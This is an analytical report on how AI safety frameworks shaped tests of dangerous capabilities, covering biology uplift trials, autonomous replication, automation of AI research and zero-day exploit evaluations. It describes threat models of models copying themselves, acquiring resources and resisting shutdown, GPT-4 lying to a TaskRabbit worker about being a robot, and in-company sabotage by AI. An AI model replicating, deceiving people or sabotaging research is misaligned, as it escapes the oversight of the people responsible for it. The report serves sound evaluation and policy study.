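| Laboratory trial, summer 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Only as evidence that companies take the risk seriously | None: Anthropic called the results ambiguous |

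Anthropic's planning trial is the clearest case of a framework shaping a test. The company started from the threshold in its policy, recruited people who were not weapons specialists, compared them with a group that could use only the internet, and judged the result against a limit from its threat analysis. Anthropic needed a limit because its policy required it to choose safeguards for two models, while RAND could publish its comparison and leave readers to decide whether the difference was large.

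OpenAI's framework also contributed to the move from written tasks to practical ones. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would work with OpenAI to study how models might help non-experts, building on earlier written tests. It said the work would follow the Preparedness Framework.

The evidence that frameworks influenced the large laboratory trial is more circumstantial. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund it, published its members' shared threshold and recommended uplift studies as a way to test part of that threshold. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, works at METR, which developed the idea of the frameworks. Hong and colleagues also mention the lack of agreement on what counts as meaningful uplift, a problem that the thresholds made pressing. But planning must have started well before May, and the main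 reason they give for the trial is scientific. Models were outscoring experts on benchmarks, and nobody knew whether this would translate into help for a novice in a laboratory.

Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, from AI companies and Stanford, argue that determining whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. Scientists with no safety framework to apply could have reached the same view.

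Having a threshold also did not ensure that a company ran a human trial. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with running one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for much the same danger. OpenAI had run a trial 18 months earlier, but on a model it had long since replaced. Paying for the laboratory trial jointly was a sensible response, since it spread the cost of a result that would be useful to all the companies.

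## Tests of autonomous replication

Anthropic has kept a threshold for biological weapons through every revision of its policy, but it dropped its threshold for autonomous replication after thirteen months. OpenAI later moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics. Evaluators kept testing for it, and models' scores rose steeply. Defenders of the frameworks can attribute these changes in policy to threat modelling, because a company that studies a danger may find that other dangers deserve more attention, while critics can suspect that Anthropic removed an inconvenient limit before its models reached it.

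### A system that pays for its own copies

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) sets out METR's threat model. It describes a system that can copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new problems in the outside world, a combination it calls "autonomous replication and adaptation". The researchers believe such a system could have far-reaching effects that are hard to anticipate, and that once a system has these abilities, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it could do.

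The threat in these tests is the model itself, whereas in the biology tests it is a person who uses a model. OpenAI also counts a model that someone has instructed to replicate. METR's 2023 proposal for company policies described the feared result as millions of model copies that nobody could practically shut down.

Whether copies of a model would multiply depends on how much each one earns and how long it runs before someone shuts it down. If, to use invented numbers, each copy cost $1,000 a month to run and earned $1,200, it would need five months to save enough for the first month of a second copy. If cloud providers and police closed every copy within three months, the population would die out. If they took a year, each copy would have time to start two more, and the population would grow. Evaluators can test whether a model could earn the $1,200, but no test of the model can show how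 quickly people would respond.

They therefore test the separate abilities needed for replication. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes four: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic divided the threat differently, putting more weight on offensive skills, such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people, alongside gathering resources and surviving.

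That paper treats copying as the essential step by which an AI could form a fleet of agents and escape control, and its title states that AI systems have already copied themselves. But copying is only one of the abilities in METR's threat model. A copy that cannot pay for its computer, or that an administrator can delete, is not hard to shut down.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

METR's outside test of GPT-4 in early 2023 was preliminary. Its staff put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, given a little money and a cloud computer, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, sending a deceptive email to a chosen person, and making sensible high-level plans.

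The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating. But they had access only to early versions, which they could not fine-tune (train further) for these tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the released version had improved in relevant ways, such as handling longer texts, and that a reliable judgement would require fine-tuning and testing that version.

In a famous episode from this work, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone. The model did make up the excuse, but the episode is weak evidence that it could have planned and carried out such a step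 alone.

In a later, more systematic METR study from 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents and gave each twelve tasks. Some were ordinary computing jobs, such as writing a script that restarts the agent when its computer reboots. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs and completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. METR warned that the results could not rule out replication by near-future agents. It expected that fine-tuning, even for purposes other than replication, could make the existing models considerably more competent.

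OpenAI ran similar tests the following year, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials on replication tasks, although GPT-4o completed some of the smaller steps. One task gave the model a cloud account and asked it to get an open-source language model running there. If the trials were independent, a model with a true success rate of 3% would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so GPT-4o's rate under these conditions was probably below 3%. Better tools or further training might have raised it.

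RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, consists of 20 evaluations, with tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

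The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The leading models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep their access to it.

An average score can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at four stages 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time. Its average is 60%, but it would complete all four in a row only about 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3). With up to five independent attempts at each stage, its chance would rise to about 77%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts someone, which success rates on separate tasks don't measure.

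The UK AI Security Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so these figures leave out the leading models of 2026. Given the trend since 2023, newer models would very probably score higher. It is less clear whether they can now complete the later stages reliably, which matters more than the average score. The institute cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told. By the end of 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

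### How the threshold left the frameworks

Companies have defined replication in quite different ways, and attached different consequences to it.

| | What a model must be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: replication "in the lab" | Pass half of a set of tasks while nobody tries to stop it | Stronger, ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, September 2023: early guess at the next level | Replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, although a focused human effort could still stop it | Safeguards that Anthropic had not yet defined |
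| OpenAI, April 2025 | Survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | OpenAI may start to track the danger formally |
| Anthropic, May 2025: general checkpoint for autonomy | Complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours | More testing and faster work on security |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold for replication | |

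Anthropic set the 2023 threshold below the level at which it thought a model could escape and spread. It wrote that a model at the threshold would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights, and it saw only a small risk that later improvements would change this. Although the threshold tested whether a model could replicate, the security measures it triggered were mainly meant to stop human thieves, who might use a stolen model as a weapon.

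The policy did improve on the GPT-4 test in one respect: it required evaluators to consider what fine-tuning could achieve, which the testers of GPT-4 had been unable to do. A model would count as having reached the threshold if it could pass with further training and better tools that cost less than 1% as much as its original training. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a more general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries.

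In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with the checkpoint and added a threshold for AI research. It no longer thought that the abilities it had chosen, "at the levels we initially considered", called for ASL-3 safeguards.

The checkpoint no longer tested replication directly. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic mentioned replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. When a model reached the checkpoint, the company would begin full testing for automated AI research and for "any additional risks", but it did not promise a replication test. Cyber operations was the only ability the policy listed as needing more investigation before Anthropic could set a threshold.

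Using software tasks instead made some sense. Many replication tasks are ordinary system administration, and a model that cannot do a few hours of software work is unlikely to keep copies of itself running for months. A low score at the checkpoint was therefore reasonable evidence that a model could not replicate. A high score was much weaker evidence that it could, because a model that programs well may still be unable to open a bank account or keep a business going.

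OpenAI's earlier framework had a single category called "model autonomy". In April 2025 OpenAI split this into three and kept only self-improvement among the dangers it formally tracks. It made replication and long-range autonomy research topics because it considered their threat models too immature. It promised to develop those threat models, work on rigorous tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

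OpenAI's definition also narrowed the topic to harm that a replicating model could cause without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that spread by breaking into well-defended computers might fall under OpenAI's cyber threshold instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves out the software-exploiting worms that METR originally included.

OpenAI also did not say what would make replication mature enough to track. For long-range autonomy, it may require a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour if the model has also reached a threshold in a tracked category. For replication, the only response it lists is to make it a tracked category, and it sets no test score or deadline that would prompt this change.

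### A better threat model or a convenient exit

Anthropic may have learned something from threat modelling. In its 2023 text, the company set a threshold that it said a model could cross while remaining unlikely to survive in the real world. After another year of work, it could reasonably have concluded that this level did not justify expensive safeguards.

There are also good arguments that replication is less central than it first seemed. Escaped copies would have to pay for their own computing, while AI companies, with vastly more hardware, kept releasing better models. The copies would soon be out of date unless they could do AI research themselves, and a threshold for AI research covers that ability more directly. To cause a catastrophe, they would probably also need skills in weapons or cyberattack, which have their own thresholds.

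But a less central danger can still make a useful threshold. Replication is more concrete than most threats from a model acting on its own, so evaluators can measure progress towards it more easily. If a model clearly cannot sustain itself, a developer has some assurance that it will not escape everyone's control. Escaped copies could also become more dangerous if companies agreed to slow AI development, since the agreement would not bind the copies and they might catch up.

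Anthropic's stated reason does not settle this argument, because it concerns the level of ability and not the threat. If the 2023 level was too low, the obvious remedy was to raise it. Anthropic's guess at the next level already included "replication in the real world", which the company could have turned into a threshold. Instead, the closest threshold in version 3.4 of its policy concerns sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

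Anthropic did not publish an analysis of the replication threat with the change, either. METR's study of the threat model came out in November 2024, a month after the new policy, so Anthropic could not have cited it. People at the two organisations may well have exchanged ideas earlier, though.

OpenAI's decision offers less support than it might seem to. Two companies ranked AI research above replication within six months, but they may not have reached similar rankings independently. OpenAI wrote that other companies' updated frameworks had informed its own, and it cited Anthropic's on another point. It also called the threat model immature, which describes how well people understand the danger rather than how large it is.

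One suspicion is that Anthropic dropped the threshold because its models were getting close to it, and the company had a plausible motive to do so. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training if a model passed the test before the ASL-3 measures were ready. When it changed the policy, it was still "developing and building" the ASL-3 safeguards for released models, so crossing the threshold that winter could have been very expensive.

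The published scores give this suspicion little support for October 2024. GPT-4o had failed all of OpenAI's replication trials that year. This suggests that the leading models were not close to replicating, but it does not show how Anthropic's models would have done on Anthropic's test, because OpenAI tested its own model on different tasks. Anthropic's own scores from that autumn, on the original tasks, would be much better evidence.

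The suspicion looks stronger for the following year. By summer 2025, two models had scored above 60% on the UK institute's tasks. This does not prove that a model would have crossed Anthropic's old threshold, because its pass mark of 50% applied to different and fewer tasks. But Anthropic would quite likely have had to address the threshold within a year of its demotion. Its 2023 policy allowed it to rewrite the test if the test was too conservative, but it would have had to do so after a model had passed, when outsiders would have had more reason to object.

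The effect on safeguards was probably modest. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 anyway, because of concerns about biological weapons. A replication threshold might have made a difference for a model like Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the baseline standard.

Anthropic appears to have had good reason to abandon the threshold it chose in 2023, but it does not appear to have given an adequate public reason for having no threshold at all. Its threat modelling led it to drop a poor threshold without setting a better one. The evidence does not show that models had already reached the old threshold when Anthropic removed it.

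Test design depended less on the threshold than either reading suggests. METR was testing replication before any company had a framework, and a government institute published a larger and more detailed set of tests after Anthropic had demoted the threshold. But the tests no longer have a fixed consequence. Anthropic can still discuss a high RepliBench score in a Risk Report, and OpenAI can use one as a reason to start tracking replication, but neither company has named a score that would oblige it to act.

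## Tests of whether AI can automate AI research

When Anthropic demoted replication in October 2024, it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The harm would be indirect. The worry is that faster research would hasten the arrival of models that can make weapons or attack computer networks, and leave people less time to test them and build safeguards. Anthropic wrote that such progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought that automated AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

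Any harm from automated AI research would be indirect, which makes it hard to build a threat model. A biologist can list the steps towards a weapon and ask where a novice would get stuck, but no such sequence leads from faster AI research to harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its scenarios for AI research "abstract, uncertain, and novel". In one, AI progresses too quickly for human oversight and governance to respond.

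In May 2025, Anthropic explained that the danger at its lower research threshold was generally sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft of the model's weights. A model that does much of a company's research has many chances to tamper with the training of its successors. Testing for this risk requires different tests from those that measure whether a model speeds up research, because a model could do a great deal of damage inside a company without making its research any faster.

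### An assistant, a replacement or a faster pace

Companies have described the feared ability in ways that call for quite different measurements.

| | What a model must do | What evaluators would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Whether the model can do one person's whole job |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | How much more researchers achieve with the model |
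| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress | Whether the model can do everyone's job, or how fast the whole field is moving and why |

Anthropic's 2025 wording sets an all-or-nothing test. A model that did 95% of a junior researcher's work and needed a colleague for the rest would not fully automate the job, even if one person could supervise ten such models. OpenAI's wording covers partial help. An evaluator could test it fairly literally by giving some research teams the model and others a human engineer, then comparing what they produce. But the projects would need to last for months, and OpenAI's phrase "highly performant" doesn't specify how good the engineer should be.

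The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers OpenAI's level low enough that models below it are not frightening in this respect. Reaching the level triggers security controls against theft of the model. The review tentatively argues that it should also trigger safeguards against misaligned models inside the company.

Google DeepMind has separate levels for acceleration and automation. It expects the two to appear together but thinks either alone could raise some of the risks.

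Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a higher threshold, for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that the February 2026 rewrite merged the two thresholds and kept the standard Anthropic had used for the higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The rewrite dropped the entry-level researcher standard and the promise that went with it, to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had dealt with the risks.

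### What it means to double the rate of progress

Readers soon found that the new wording could mean either doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or doubling the productivity of the people who improve them. In April 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.1 partly to clarify that it meant the rate of improvement.

Version 3.4 gives an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", as if the company had kept its old methods and bought nine times as much computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

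one ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9

two ordinary years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

Growth compounds each year, so the answer is 81 rather than 18. An 18-fold scale-up would equal only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

More productive researchers might not achieve this, because they mainly improve algorithms, while the supply of computing power depends on chips, buildings and electricity. The next table keeps the growth in computing power at threefold and shows what happens as algorithms improve faster.

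| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain from algorithms in a year | Effective scale-up | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| One and a half times as fast | 5.2× | 16× | 1.25 |
| Twice as fast | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Three times as fast | 27× | 81× | 2 |

On these figures, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Making researchers twice as productive might not even double the pace of algorithmic progress, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run and the easiest ideas may already have been found. Anthropic notes in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be well below the threshold.

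Anthropic had to revise the definition again in July, partly because it was unclear whether the threshold would be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed the same. For example, new ideas might become so scarce that progress without AI would fall to threefold a year, and AI tools might bring it back up to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate, since ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, but the overall trend would look unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count because the trend might continue as before, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster.

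Under Anthropic's current test, progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

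### From fixed tasks to a staff survey

Evaluators began with tasks they could score. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers on behalf of Epoch AI. Most predicted that a system able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate AI research. They also asked for harder, more open-ended tasks and closer attention to reliability.

METR's RE-Bench, published that November, met part of this request. METR had both AI agents and human experts attempt its seven research engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents, so a company that tested only short attempts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about longer work.

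Google DeepMind used RE-Bench when it judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its autonomy threshold, according to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT. RE-Bench was useful for this because a model that fails at research engineering is unlikely to automate a laboratory. A high score would have been much harder to interpret, because people had already chosen the problems, set up the computer and written the scoring program.

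METR's other measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, using a collection of mostly software tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Since GPT-4, the horizon has doubled roughly every five months.

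The growth in time horizons is impressive, but no point on the scale is known to correspond to the ability of an entry-level researcher. A junior employee's project might take months. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time if it could not notice and repair its failures, though with good error correction it might do far better. Using the time horizon to judge whether a model has reached the threshold requires guessing how much of research resembles the tasks METR timed.

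Anthropic also built its own tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists two suites of AI research tasks. One includes speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, training a language model, writing a compiler and teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. The card then lists an "internal model use survey", which had become the main evidence by the next model.

### Sixteen members of staff

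Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and decided that it had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Most of the company's autonomy tests were no longer informative because its models had reached the top of the scale. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic relied instead on a survey, which asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months.

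Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company's Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five never answered the question directly. The other 15 all eventually chose the lowest answer.

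That answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it impossible, so even a unanimous result would not have supported a claim that the risk was very low.

METR found other problems with the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading over the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges. METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster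 when it had made them 19% slower.

METR's most important objection is to Anthropic's threat model, specifically the argument that a model which could not fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. Research could go much faster without any researcher being replaced if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose what to investigate. The entry-level threshold did not cover that possibility, so even a perfect survey about that threshold would not have shown how much models could speed up research.

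METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence did more to support the verdict than the test Anthropic had built around its threshold. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections but that the system for deciding this had "broken down", though he added that other companies' systems were worse.

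In February, Anthropic called its own assessments more subjective than it would like. In the same statement, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was close to the affirmative case that crossing the threshold would have required. As with the biological safeguards for Opus 4, the company took a precaution without resolving its doubts about the model's capabilities.

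Two weeks later Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of the timing, given the pressure on staff not to declare a crossing. But Anthropic had just published the analysis that a crossing would have required, and it moved this kind of analysis into its regular Risk Reports. The greater loss is that there is no longer a warning level below the extreme one. Version 3.4 itself suggests that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and the removed threshold was at least earlier.

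Since then, Anthropic has sometimes avoided the measurement by comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This approach sensibly saves effort on weaker models, but someone still has to assess the strongest model.

### Conflicting evidence from late 2026

Researchers outside the companies have tried testing AI agents on whole research projects instead of engineering tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two such tests. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the paper's original authors judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the research both times.

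Two projects are a small sample, but the results are evidence that those agents could not replace a whole research staff. The results are much less informative about the rate of progress, because an agent that cannot answer an open question well may still carry out a human's idea in a day instead of a month.

Learning about the rate requires looking inside a company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. A Chinese news report on the document, 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), quotes Google as saying that AI agents write most of its production code and fix bugs, but that people must still review changes before submission. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, notes that the model card lists both of Google's research levels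 as not reached, and puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%.

Models have mastered many of the engineering tests of 2024, but the pace of research at Google has not clearly changed. If Google is typical, the researchers Owen interviewed were too optimistic about how much models' engineering ability would speed up research.

Google's leaders described the situation differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said that same month that the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models building the next version together, 凤凰网 also reports. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive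 AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

These statements may not contradict the October report. Kavukcuoglu spoke several weeks later, when models were improving quickly. AI can also be a major factor in progress that continues at its old rate, if it makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which is the case Anthropic excluded in July. An executive promoting a product also has reason to emphasise self-improvement, while a company assessing itself against its own threshold has reason to play it down. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the company's internal measurements.

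Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing that progress had clearly sped up since the summer and that AI's growing part in developing its successors was an important reason, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). Anthropic's threshold describes faster progress caused by automation, so whether it has been reached depends on the size of the speed-up. A 30% increase in the rate would turn a year of ninefold progress into one of 17-fold progress, which most people would notice but which is far short of the 81-fold progress that doubling the rate would produce.

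### A threshold ahead of its measurements

Anthropic's survey is direct evidence that a threshold shaped a test. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, and its main question restated the threshold almost word for word. Without the policy, nobody would have had much reason to ask 16 people whether a model could replace an L4. But the survey was a poor test, and better ones came from elsewhere, including from METR, which had no frontier model of its own to assess against a threshold.

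Once the threshold was defined as a rate of progress, Anthropic could in principle calculate whether it had been crossed, but only slowly. Three months at double speed would produce a threefold effective scale-up instead of the usual 1.7-fold, but one unusually large training run could produce the same gap. Waiting for several models would make the cause clearer, but by then progress would have been faster for perhaps a year, and the threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects instead of one it has observed, but that decision again depends on its staff's judgement.

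Some of the missing measurements are not technically difficult. METR recommended that Anthropic track its algorithmic efficiency and its spending on different research inputs, and that it let survey respondents answer with any percentage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. The ratings are currently Epoch's own opinions. A company could replace them with records of whether a person or an AI did each task in the past month, and would see automation spreading from coding to choosing experiments well before the overall rate of progress had doubled.

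## Tests of cyberattack ability

In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the highest level of its Preparedness Framework for the first time, because of the danger of cyberattack. OpenAI had written the threshold more than a year earlier and now had to apply it to a product it wanted to release.

### Two ways to reach "Critical"

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit existing kinds of attack, for example by automating them. "Critical" is meant for a new kind of threat, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions.

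One condition is that the model, "without human intervention", can produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. The other condition is that the model, given only a general goal, can plan new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

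OpenAI's threat model for these conditions was that one person or group could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. Neither condition mentions novices or uplift, so evaluators don't have to recruit volunteers or choose a baseline year. But OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or which ones count as "critical".

### A perfect score and a new set of flaws

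OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even with the model at its lowest reasoning effort. This benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has to build a working exploit. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is running any code the attacker chooses.

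OpenAI suspected contamination, that is, that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Staff therefore built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch by the technology company noze, cites OpenAI's figures for this set of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

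Differences in scoring may explain some of the fall from 100% to 39%, which the commentary treats as a sign of how saturated the old test was. The ExploitBench score combines five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution. If 39% is the success rate for a single attempt, a model would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a model that fails to exploit a flaw once will often fail again. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable, because both models took the same test and Astra scored more than three times as high.

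Exploiting known flaws cannot by itself show that a model meets a condition about unknown ones. During the new test, however, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits. In another OpenAI test, models attacked software similar to what OpenAI uses to confine its own models. The software's makers did not know about 21 of the 22 flaws in this test. Astra succeeded on 10 of the targets and Sol on one.

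### A browser and an operating system

OpenAI's own security experts then ran the tests that most closely match the wording of the threshold. They asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

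Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that opening a file in the browser was enough for the attack to run commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

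OpenAI says it wanted to know whether Astra could autonomously develop functional zero-day exploits against real, hardened targets, which is almost the wording of the threshold. Security researchers normally guide the AI agents they work with, but OpenAI deliberately excluded such guidance from the test. The match between the threshold's wording and the test's design is strong evidence that the threshold shaped the test.

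Some tests of this kind were developed without a threshold. In the security company Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, models attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set method of attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date phone.

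### Whether two targets are "many"

The table sets the words of the threshold beside the evidence.

| Threshold | Evidence for Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system, and others in Irregular's tests | Little |
| "of all severity levels" | Mostly severe flaws, with some lesser ones | A systematic test across the levels |
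| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One hardened browser and one hardened operating system | More hardened targets, especially in industry and infrastructure |
| No human intervention | Experts set the goal and gave no ideas | Experts noticed that the first browser attack was on a weaker version and sent Astra back |
| "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Success in at least one attempt at 9 of Irregular's 10 multi-stage attack scenarios | Evidence that the targets were hardened and the strategies new |

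Two targets are too few to count as "many" in the literal sense, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened systems. In its browser test, for example, the sandbox that normally contains such an attack was off. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges, but this is weak evidence of a limit, because a model with a one-in-three chance at each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also tested without access to the public internet, which Astra had in OpenAI's expert-led tests, and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

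OpenAI's public summary is worded more loosely than its threshold. OpenAI writes that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which leaves out "critical" and softens "without human intervention". OpenAI does not state which of the two conditions Astra met, although the summary clearly follows the one about exploits. It published pass marks for its biology tests of Astra but none for its cyber tests, so outsiders cannot tell which result was decisive.

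The verdict was still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software in the world, and a model that can break one of each within two days can probably break many less protected systems. OpenAI resolved the doubt by treating the threshold as crossed, whereas critics of vague thresholds expect companies to resolve doubts in favour of releasing a model without new safeguards. However, OpenAI announced the crossing only when it was ready to call its safeguards good enough, and a reputation for exceptional ability may also help sell a model.

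### Closer to the harm than biology tests

Evaluators can safely have a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot let volunteers grow a dangerous virus. A program can often check whether the attack worked, for instance by checking for a secret string that the model had to retrieve from the target. Results also arrive quickly. Astra's attack on the operating system took less than half a day, while the volunteers in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worked for eight weeks. Because researchers keep disclosing new flaws, evaluators can replace a test that models may have memorised.

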